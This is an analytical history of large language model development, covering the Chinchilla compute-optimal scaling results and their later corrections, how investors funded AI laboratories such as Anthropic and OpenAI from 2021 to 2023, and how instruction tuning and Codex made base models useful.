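Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, and analysed the results in three ways. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

Researchers at DeepMind trained models of many sizes, training each size four times for different lengths of time, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had been trained on. They then fitted a power law to these results.

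In "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), DeepMind researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At a given budget, a very small model has too little capacity and a very large one sees too little text, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to estimate the best model size, then extrapolated the trend to larger budgets.

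**A loss formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This has the same core as the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2019: a floor (E), a penalty for limited model size and a penalty for limited data.

The formula leads directly to the best split. Compute is fixed, so a model with 1 percent more parameters must see about 1 percent fewer tokens. The change is worth making as long as it reduces the size penalty by more than it increases the data penalty. At the best split the two effects are equal:

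α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Combining this with C = 6 × N × D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, it grows as C^0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

DeepMind's estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50 from the training curves, 0.49 from the fixed budgets and 0.46 from the formula. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended 0.73. With ten times the compute, DeepMind would make both the model and the dataset about three times as large, whereas OpenAI advised putting most of the increase into the model.

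DeepMind estimated that the compute used to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, would have been best used on a model of between 40 billion and 70 billion. It then trained Chinchilla, a model at the top of this range, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the fixed budgets, which made it a demanding test of the estimate.

| Test | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
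|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge, five examples | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On BIG-bench it did worse on four tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. The extra training text seems to have helped more with knowledge and reading than with formal reasoning.

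The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla did not isolate the effects of model size and the amount of training text. DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the new optimiser improved the loss by itself, and they had only two large runs to compare. But Chinchilla's lead was wide and covered nearly every kind of task, and it needed only about a quarter of the compute to run. A laboratory had good reason to prefer it even if some of the lead came from the other changes.

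### What GPT-3's budget could have bought

Chinchilla saw 20 tokens for every parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb. To apply it to GPT-3, put D = 20 × N into the formula for compute:

3.14 × 10²³ = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N = √(3.14 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third of GPT-3's size on more than three times as much text. The table below estimates how much this would have improved the loss, using a 2024 correction of DeepMind's formula. The first row shows the split that OpenAI recommended in January 2020, based on its own scaling law. The last column shows the compute a run with 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach each row's loss, as a share of GPT-3's compute.

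| Split of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Compute needed at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling law | 500 billion | 105 billion | 2.05 | 19% |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.01 | 61% |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 1.99 | 100% |

(DeepMind used different text and tokens, so these losses are not comparable with those in the GPT-3 paper.)

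OpenAI's split wasted about 40 percent of the training compute. The scaling law recommended a model three times as large as GPT-3, which would have wasted far more. The first row may even understate the error in that recommendation, because the formula underestimates the loss of models that see very few tokens per parameter.

Megatron-Turing NLG did worse. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.99, no better than that of the 51-billion-parameter model in the table, although it used 2.7 times as much compute. This makes its poor result on LAMBADA much less surprising. Microsoft and Nvidia had added parameters when models already had too many for the amount of training data.

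Running GPT-3 also takes about 3.4 times as much computation per token as running a model with 51 billion parameters. For a company selling access, this could easily matter more than the wasted training compute, because the company trains the model once but runs it every time a customer uses it.

### Why OpenAI had favoured larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Laboratories usually lower it gradually during training, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so a short run stopped while the learning rate was still high, and its loss was worse than it would have been with a schedule fitted to its length.

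This turned out to be a minor cause, though it was a sensible guess. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. These are their results on one of two datasets.

| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close reproduction of OpenAI's method | 0.84 |
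| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. They reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens per training step.)

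A model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out when it counted compute, which excluded about 10 percent of the total for a large model but about 90 percent for the smallest ones.

The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they needed extra tokens to complete it. This made small models appear to need more data than they did. As a result, the number of tokens needed seemed to grow slowly as compute increased, and the best model size seemed to grow fast.

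Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to OpenAI's decision to leave embedding parameters out of its count. They started from DeepMind's loss formula, removed the embedding parameters, and simulated models in OpenAI's range of sizes. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, roughly matching OpenAI's. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

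The two studies attribute different shares of the error to each cause, but both found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little and that the problem came from OpenAI's small models. Each distortion was largest for the smallest models and faded as models grew, which changed the slope of the fitted line. A small error in slope matters little within the measured range, but OpenAI was extending the line to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the study.

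### DeepMind's own error

DeepMind's paper contained a mistake as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published loss formula disagreed with the rest of the paper. At Chinchilla's scale, the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods supported the 20 that DeepMind used. The paper also gave far too narrow a range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

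"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" refitted DeepMind's formula without access to the original data. It used 240 of the runs, recovered from a chart in DeepMind's paper by reading each loss from the colour of its dot.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

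The new fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the cause was the fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them. This made the errors so small that the program stopped too early. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which noticeably shifted its predictions.

The objection was correct, and it strengthened Chinchilla's main result, since all three methods now agreed. Later checks found smaller faults. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15 percent from those that a standard formula gives, but the best ratio stays near 20 training tokens per parameter either way. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed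 that fitting parabolas to the results at each fixed compute budget gives a slightly wrong answer even with perfect data. Using published data from Meta's Llama 3, the paper estimated that this error would waste 6.5 percent of the compute in a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better data lowered it. A ratio of 20 is also meant only to give the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now often train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

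### Right about the trend, wrong about the split

OpenAI's scaling law forecast GPT-3's loss accurately even though the model size it recommended was ten times too large, because loss changes little with how compute is divided between model size and training data. By the corrected formula, the model OpenAI trained and the one it should have trained differ in loss by 0.8 percent. The accurate forecast therefore could not confirm the recommended model size.

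The mistake spread because other laboratories trusted both parts of the result. Most of the models in the first table were trained on between 0.5 and 3 tokens per parameter. Google used 1.4 for PaLM, which it published six days after DeepMind's paper. The same compute could have trained a model of about 144 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, but training runs take months to prepare, so the PaLM team may have had no chance to change the ratio.

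Belief in the scaling trend was enough to justify a large run, but a laboratory could still design the run badly. DeepMind, which Branwen had described as lacking conviction, found the error by using compute for hundreds of smaller experiments. A group in more of a hurry to build the next giant model might have skipped them.

The correction was mostly encouraging for anyone deciding whether to fund a laboratory in 2022. Poor design had caused some of the disappointing results from larger models, and laboratories could train better models without larger budgets. The correction was less encouraging for the leading laboratories. DeepMind had published its method, so a newcomer with GPT-3's budget could now expect to train a better model than GPT-3 and serve it to customers at a third of the cost.

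The correction also made the supply of text a more serious limit. Under OpenAI's advice, a laboratory could keep improving its models mainly by buying more chips. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, some 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Branwen predicted that dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, would stop growing at PaLM's size while laboratories caught up on data.

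## 2021 to January 2023: who funded the laboratories and who declined

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $2 billion in OpenAI but did not announce it. Two months later Anthropic, which several of the people who built GPT-3 had just founded, announced that it had raised $124 million. The announcement named no venture capital firm, although the scaling papers were public by then. The absence of venture capital firms is hard to interpret, because an investor could have declined without having heard of GPT-3 or after studying it closely.

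### Anthropic's first backers

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led Anthropic's May 2021 round. Anthropic (2021) also named James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic also named Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors in that round.

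Half the investors named in the second round came from one business, so their judgements were not independent. Ellison ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Singh was a senior executive at FTX. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts Bankman-Fried's investment at $500 million and dates it to October 2021. If this is correct, he supplied about 71 percent of the money in the two rounds.

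The same article links Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and Moskovitz through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Tallinn was already worried before the deal. Six months earlier, Fortune (2020) described him as a donor to two institutes that studied the dangers of superhuman AI and an early backer of OpenAI. He later explained why he invested in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He hoped that investors who cared about safety could steer the companies, but he now thinks the plan failed.

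Someone with this aim could sensibly invest even if a profit was unlikely. Tallinn still needed Anthropic to build capable models, since a laboratory far behind the others would have had little influence. His investment is therefore good evidence that he took powerful AI seriously, but weaker evidence that he expected to make money. It is also little evidence that he believed in scaling laws, because people were worrying about superhuman AI long before anyone measured a scaling law.

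Bankman-Fried's cheque is the largest and the hardest to learn from. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud at FTX, so the amount he risked is a poor guide to what a careful investor would have risked. (FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what he had paid.)

Anthropic did not promise these investors a quick return. Dario Amodei said in the first announcement that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". In the second, he said it would explore the "predictable scaling properties of machine learning systems" and the unpredictable ways abilities and safety problems emerge. The company had about 40 employees by then, so the second round came to roughly $14.5 million per employee, most of it presumably for computing.

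Even these sums were small for a company that believed in scaling. At the price of compute used to estimate GPT-3's cost at $4.4 million, a run with as much compute as GPT-4 would have cost nearly $300 million. The first round could not have paid for such a run, and the second could have paid for only one, with little room for mistakes. Chips were getting cheaper, but anyone who agreed with Amodei about scaling had to expect him to ask for much more money later.

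In an interview transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Tom Brown, another founder, says of the company's start, "We didn't seem like we were going to be successful at all." The famous names and $1 billion in funding were at OpenAI, and Brown and his colleagues did not know whether they would make a product. His account is consistent with Amodei's memory of being certain about scaling, since a person can be sure that larger models will be better without being sure that his own company will build them.

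### Twenty-one refusals

Anjney Midha, the venture investor who later interviewed Amodei about GPT-2, helped Anthropic look for its first funding. By his account, he introduced the founders to 22 venture firms, and 21 declined. The count appears in the subtitle of the 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (April 2026). According to Podcast Digest's machine-written summary of the episode, *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, most of the investors asked "what's GPT-3?"

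The reported number of investors is more reliable than the question attributed to them. 20VC's own page for the episode does not mention GPT-3, and the summary has errors elsewhere. It merges Liam and Doge, two researchers at another company Midha backs, into one person called "Liam Doge". It also credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with closing a $100 million seed round, reduced from a hoped-for $500 million, but Bankman-Fried came in later and Amazon did not invest until 2023. Midha probably did tell a story about investors who had never heard of GPT-3, but how many there were and their exact words are uncertain.

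Even if the summary is accurate, the question alone can't explain the refusals. Midha was introducing these investors to the people who had built GPT-3, so anyone who took the meeting could get an excellent answer before deciding. Unfamiliarity with GPT-3 would still have mattered, because an investor who had first heard of it that afternoon had no earlier results to compare it with. That investor was in much the same position as the people who saw only a bad translation from GPT-2.

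Other accounts give other reasons. Video Highlight's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, a second machine-written summary of the same episode, says investors struggled to see what the scaling recipe could do, even with the evidence from GPT-3's makers in front of them. Casado (2023), in *Anjney Midha*, wrote that "most of the industry was skeptical that AI scaling laws would hold" when Anthropic began. Both accounts describe disbelief in scaling, but in Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a 2026 interview with a full transcript, Midha recalls people who turned Anthropic down because they were already investors in OpenAI. Those investors may have believed in scaling as firmly as Anthropic did.

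Ignorance, disbelief and conflicts of interest probably all contributed to the 21 refusals, in unknown proportions. The people telling the story have an interest in it. Midha has money in Anthropic and runs a business that supplies AI laboratories with computing power, and Martin Casado was announcing that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had hired Midha. The story makes both men look good. It is still plausible, because Anthropic's own list of backers includes no venture firms. But venture firms turn down nearly every company they consider, so 21 refusals out of 22 would be normal for an ordinary start-up.

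Anthropic also lacked most of what these firms usually look for. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* reports that in 2021 the company had no public product or revenue and was trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei, its president, told the magazine that people did not see AI as a "super sexy, exciting thing that you would want to invest in".

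Events two years later help to separate the explanations. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had made GPT famous, and venture investors knew what it was. According to Forbes, most traditional firms still shied away from Anthropic, because it now looked like an also-ran that would need billions to catch OpenAI. They doubted that Anthropic would capture enough of the gains. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who led the round that May, called it "a big leap of faith, but this was the team that built GPT-3". She had to write two long memos to persuade her partners.

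虎嗅网 gives Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic as about 13.56 percent. If his $500 million bought that stake at the time, he valued the company at about $3.7 billion. Clark reported Spark's investment while it was still under way, in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*. Anthropic's valuation would then have risen by only about a tenth in a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Either Bankman-Fried had overpaid, or professional investors took a long time to decide that Anthropic could share in OpenAI's success. The second explanation looks right in hindsight, but both were reasonable in early 2023.

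### Microsoft raises its stake

Microsoft knew more than any of these firms. It supplied OpenAI's computing and had bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020. Even so, the surviving emails about its second investment concern business. In February 2021 Sam Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. He wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", so that Microsoft would be enthusiastic about investing again soon.

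Altman clearly thought Microsoft cared about money and speed. His willingness to make concessions also suggests he had few other sources for $2 billion, though sellers often sound accommodating when they want to close a deal.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2021 but did not disclose the investment until January 2023. A venture firm considering Anthropic in the spring of 2021 therefore could not know that the investor with the best view of OpenAI's work had just agreed to triple its commitment. The loss curves were public, but this agreement was probably the most useful private information in the market. It would have strengthened the case for large models, but it would also have shown that Anthropic's main rival was about to have up to 16 times as much new money as Anthropic.

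By 2022 Microsoft wanted proof that customers would pay. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes at the time that the goal people in the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. In response, OpenAI expanded its sales staff.

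The revenue target was probably a test of whether anyone could turn the models' abilities into products, since $10 billion was a hundred times the target and too large to depend on that year's revenue. Microsoft had watched GPT-3 for two years by then and still wanted to know. It believed in scaling enough to keep negotiating, but apparently not enough to spend $10 billion on better models alone.

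In an internal email in April 2022, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. GeekWire reported on the email when Elon Musk's lawyer produced it in court.

The email is the best evidence that Nadella expected a great deal from OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. His worry about becoming IBM makes sense only if he thought OpenAI might become enormous. He seems to have thought useful abilities and products were likely enough to plan for, and to have worried mainly about who would profit from them. The email does not show why he expected so much, and scaling curves may have had little to do with it. Customers' interest in OpenAI's coding tools would have given him the same worry.

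Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce chips. It was also, in his words, "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". The lost chips and the dependency make the decision more impressive than the cash alone would. In 2019 Microsoft could expect to gain from the cloud business even if the models performed poorly. But once it had given up much of its own programme, a failure at OpenAI would have left it without a good alternative.

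Negotiations over Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI began in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. ChatGPT's success therefore can't have prompted the talks, although it may have affected the final terms. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Microsoft's access could have let it see results seven months before outsiders did, so it was not necessarily acting on faith when the talks began.

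The companies completed the deal in January 2023. That month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total of $13 billion invested in OpenAI since 2019. If it would otherwise lose the whole investment, Microsoft needed a 14 percent chance of that return to break even, not counting the years of waiting. A footnote described a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years and halve the chance needed. When Smith wrote the memo, ChatGPT was already the fastest-growing consumer application in history, so the memo is poor evidence of what Microsoft had expected the previous summer.

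### How likely did success have to be?

Investing in a laboratory for profit meant accepting all four claims in the chain, from falling loss to the laboratory's own share of the gain. Sensible people could reach very different estimates of the chance that all four would hold. For example, a hypothetical person who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, provided that the ones before it held, would arrive at 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, while someone who gave each claim 50 percent would arrive at 0.5⁴, or 6 percent.

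Now suppose that one investor had bought the whole of Anthropic's first round for $124 million, and that the company's later sales of new shares diluted the holding to 10 percent. If Anthropic grew to be worth $10 billion, the holding would be worth $1 billion. If it failed, the holding would be worth nothing. With p as the chance of success, the investor breaks even when

p × $1 billion = $124 million, so p = 12.4%

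The last column of the table asks for more than breaking even, because investors could have earned something elsewhere.

| Value of Anthropic if it succeeds | Value of the 10% holding | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to earn 20% a year for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | impossible | impossible |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 12.4% | 31% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 1.24% | 3.1% |

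If a $10 billion company is possible, the investor who put the probability at 41 percent should invest and the one who put it at 6 percent should not. If a $100 billion company is possible, both should invest. If Anthropic could never be worth more than $1 billion, which would be a triumph for most start-ups, even certainty would not justify investing. The size of company an investor could imagine therefore mattered at least as much as the odds. Someone who gave each claim a 50 percent chance but thought a $100 billion company was possible had a far better reason to invest than a firm believer in scaling who thought $1 billion was the limit.

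However, the same argument would justify backing more companies than an investor could afford. Founders of many kinds of company can describe a market worth $100 billion, and nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance. To back Anthropic in particular, an investor needed some reason to think its small chance was real, and in 2021 the best available reason was the scaling trend together with the people who had measured it.

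### Why an informed investor could still decline

A fund can accept a 6 percent chance of success, with everything lost otherwise, only if it makes many such bets. Anthropic's first round, at $124 million, was too large for a fund to make many bets of that size. Spark raised early-stage funds of $450 million in 2019 and $700 million in 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *Spark Capital*. The round would have taken 28 percent of the 2019 fund or 18 percent of the 2021 fund.

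Spark could have bought part of Anthropic's round. Its $75 million investment in 2023 was the largest in its history and used about 5 percent of a $1.4 billion fund. The same share of the $450 million fund would have been about $24 million, a fifth of what Anthropic raised. To fill the round, a firm of that size would have needed several others to agree with it, and later investors would then have diluted its holding as the training runs grew. Tallinn and Moskovitz could invest their own fortunes without anyone's approval.

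The wait for a product was also a problem for venture funds. They usually have about ten years to return their investors' money, but their managers need to raise the next fund long before that. Spark raised new funds in 2016, 2019 and 2021. An investment that produced only research papers for two or three years would have been awkward to present to the pension funds and universities whose money the managers invest. Anthropic released its first Claude assistant almost two years after its first funding round.

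An investor who fully believed in scaling laws could have declined to back Anthropic for that reason. If compute decides which models are best, the laboratory with the most money should win, and in 2021 that was plainly OpenAI. Such an investor might have looked for OpenAI shares instead, or bought shares in Nvidia, which would sell chips to whichever laboratory won. Amodei and his colleagues could answer that they knew how to get more from each dollar of compute than their rivals did, but this was very hard for outsiders to check.

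Technical knowledge gave investors only limited help. An investor who understood the papers could see strong evidence that loss fell with scale, and would not have needed to use the meeting to ask about GPT-3, but would also have noticed that the papers contained little about products or profits. Asking experts would often have led to a refusal as well, because most language researchers doubted that scale was enough.

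### A record that winners wrote

Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion after its first week on the stock market. At that price, the imaginary 10 percent holding would be worth $160 billion, and a one-in-1,300 chance of that outcome would have justified buying it. Almost any refusal to invest looks foolish in hindsight, but no document from 2021 or 2022 in this history shows anyone predicting a valuation that high.

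People who declined to invest now judge their decisions by the result, too. Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank has called passing on Anthropic in 2023 a "mistake" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns*). He missed an enormous profit, but whether he reasoned badly depends on what he knew in 2023 and what else he could have done with the money.

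Failed bets leave much less of a record than successful ones. Suppose twenty founders in 2021 were all certain of their ideas, and two were right. Podcasters in 2026 would invite those two, and both would truthfully remember being certain. Listeners would conclude that certainty leads to success, although the other eighteen founders were just as certain. Tallinn's record has the same gap. Semafor reports that he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, but introduces him by naming Anthropic and DeepMind. Measuring his foresight would require examining his other investments too.

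The court documents have a different bias, because Musk's side selected them. Musk wanted to show that Microsoft expected to profit from a charity, so his lawyers had reason to produce the $92 billion memo and the IBM email, but not any email in which an executive called the models a dead end. This makes Microsoft look more far-sighted than a complete archive might.

Nadella had the opposite interest in court, where stressing the risk helped his defence and also made the decision look bolder. He testified that the return could just as easily have been zero, and that Microsoft had backed a laboratory "no one else was willing to fund". The claim about other funders is an exaggeration. Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85 percent of what OpenAI's partners had contributed, so other investors had put in about $176 million.

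Altman's email of February 2021, Murati's notes, Nadella's IBM comparison and Anthropic's two announcements deserve the most weight because they were written before the result was known. They show that these people expected large models to matter and were still working out how to sell them. None of the published passages gives a probability. The people who put billions of dollars into the laboratories did not record how sure they were in numbers that anyone could check, as the forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics had done.

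## 2020 to 2022: how fine-tuning made base models useful

When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with similar requests. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI announced in January 2022, began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The answer Axios printed adds that they sent the pictures back so everyone could see them. Both models had learned from the same web pages. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the fine-tuning took less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining.

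### Why GPT-3 did not answer

GPT-3's response was a good prediction of web text, since such a request on the web probably comes from a list of exercises. A larger model with a lower loss might only have written a more convincing list.

In a similar example, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the purpose of one variable in a short program. It wrote four possible answers labelled A to D, as in a multiple-choice exam. In other attempts, it answered the question about half the time. GPT-3 often did the wrong task even when it could do the right one.

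Customers therefore had to write prompts whose most natural continuation was the text they wanted. They could use few-shot prompting, but that made every request more expensive because the model processes the whole prompt each time. A 50-token question preceded by 1,000 tokens of examples takes about 21 times as much processing as the question alone.

The wording of a prompt also mattered a great deal. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used ten wordings to ask GPT-3 whether one sentence followed from another. GPT-3 scored 58.8 percent with one wording and a median of 53 percent with the other nine, while guessing would score about 50 percent. A customer who tried one of those nine could have concluded that GPT-3 could not do the task.

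Even OpenAI's researchers had to search for good prompts. Two InstructGPT researchers held a contest, each spending an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's instruction. The winning text improved GPT-3's output considerably, and they used GPT-3 with this text as a stronger baseline for their fine-tuned models.

Customers seem to have adapted to how GPT-3 worked. When OpenAI wanted plain instructions for training, it found that people rarely sent them to GPT-3, so it paid contractors to write some. Anyone who judged demand by how people used GPT-3 would therefore have missed most of the people who just wanted to ask for something.

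### Codex and the value of continuing code

Some customers want what a base model already does, which is continue text. A programmer who has typed the start of a function wants the rest of it, so a model that continues code well is useful even if it can't follow instructions.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They tested the result, Codex, on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes a function in plain English. The model writes the function, and a computer runs it against an average of 7.7 checks. The model gets credit only if the function passes all of them.

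| Model | Parameters | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 billion | 0% |
| GPT-J, whose training text was 8 percent code | 6 billion | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |
| Codex, tuned further on correct functions | 12 billion | 37.7% |

The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading code-completion tool at the time, solved 2.6 percent.

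More attempts helped a lot. With 100 attempts at each problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 70.2 percent of the problems at least once, and the further-tuned version solved 77.5 percent. A customer can benefit from the extra attempts only if checks already exist to identify a correct solution. Without checks, picking the attempt that the further-tuned model had given the highest average probability per token solved 44.5 percent.

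The loss on code still followed a power law after fine-tuning. The exponent for model size was −0.13, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 8.6 percent, compared with the 5.1 percent Kaplan and colleagues had found for ordinary text. This supported the case for scaling, since it suggested that larger models would also perform better when fine-tuned for specialized tasks.

Codex, however, is a poor example of fine-tuning with little compute, because it trained on 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 gave no better final result than starting from scratch, although training converged faster. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training no longer mattered. Codex seems to have learned most of its programming during fine-tuning.

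### Training on instructions

Google's FLAN used far less additional training and aimed at a more general skill. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its examples into instructions. Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They hoped that training a model on many instructions, a method called instruction tuning, would teach it to follow new ones.

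To test this fairly, the researchers sorted the datasets into 12 types of task. For each type they tested, they trained a separate version of the model without any datasets of that type. For example, the version tested on judging whether one statement follows from another had been trained on translation and question answering, but not on that kind of judgement.

The base model had 137 billion parameters. After tuning, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt and the tuned model used the best prompt wording for each dataset. On ten datasets, it beat GPT-3 even when only GPT-3 had examples. The tuning used about 250 million tokens, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training text.

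Instruction tuning helped little when the task was to finish a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. We should expect this if instruction tuning mainly gets a model to do the right task, because the base model was already doing that here.

Wei and colleagues also tuned models of five sizes. On types of task absent from the tuning, the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters improved substantially, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks uses up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general. If this pattern held generally, only laboratories that could afford very large models would benefit from instruction tuning.

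This wasn't a general rule. A month later Sanh and colleagues published T0, which had only 11 billion parameters but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not been trained on. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved with tuning. The researchers suggested two reasons for the difference from FLAN. T0's base model was first trained to fill gaps in text, which often works better than next-token prediction alone as preparation for such tasks. Their instructions, written by 36 contributors, were also more varied. One, for example, was phrased as a website administrator asking whether to merge two questions.

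T0's success was partly due to its base model, which was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as GPT-3. But tuning also helped. Without it, the base model did worse than GPT-3 at judging whether one statement follows from another, while T0 did better than GPT-3.

In October 2022 Google applied the method to PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter base model. Chung, Hou and colleagues trained it on 1,836 tasks, some of which included written-out reasoning (*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, 2022). The tuned model, Flan-PaLM, scored an average of 9.4 percentage points higher than PaLM on a group of difficult tests, and the tuning used about 0.2 percent as much compute as pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 15.5 points, so small models could benefit too.

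### Learning from people's preferences

FLAN and T0 learned from examples with a correct answer. Many requests have no single correct answer, and imitating what people wrote is then a fairly crude way to learn. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that training by imitation does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also teaches the model to copy people's bad writing as well as their good writing.

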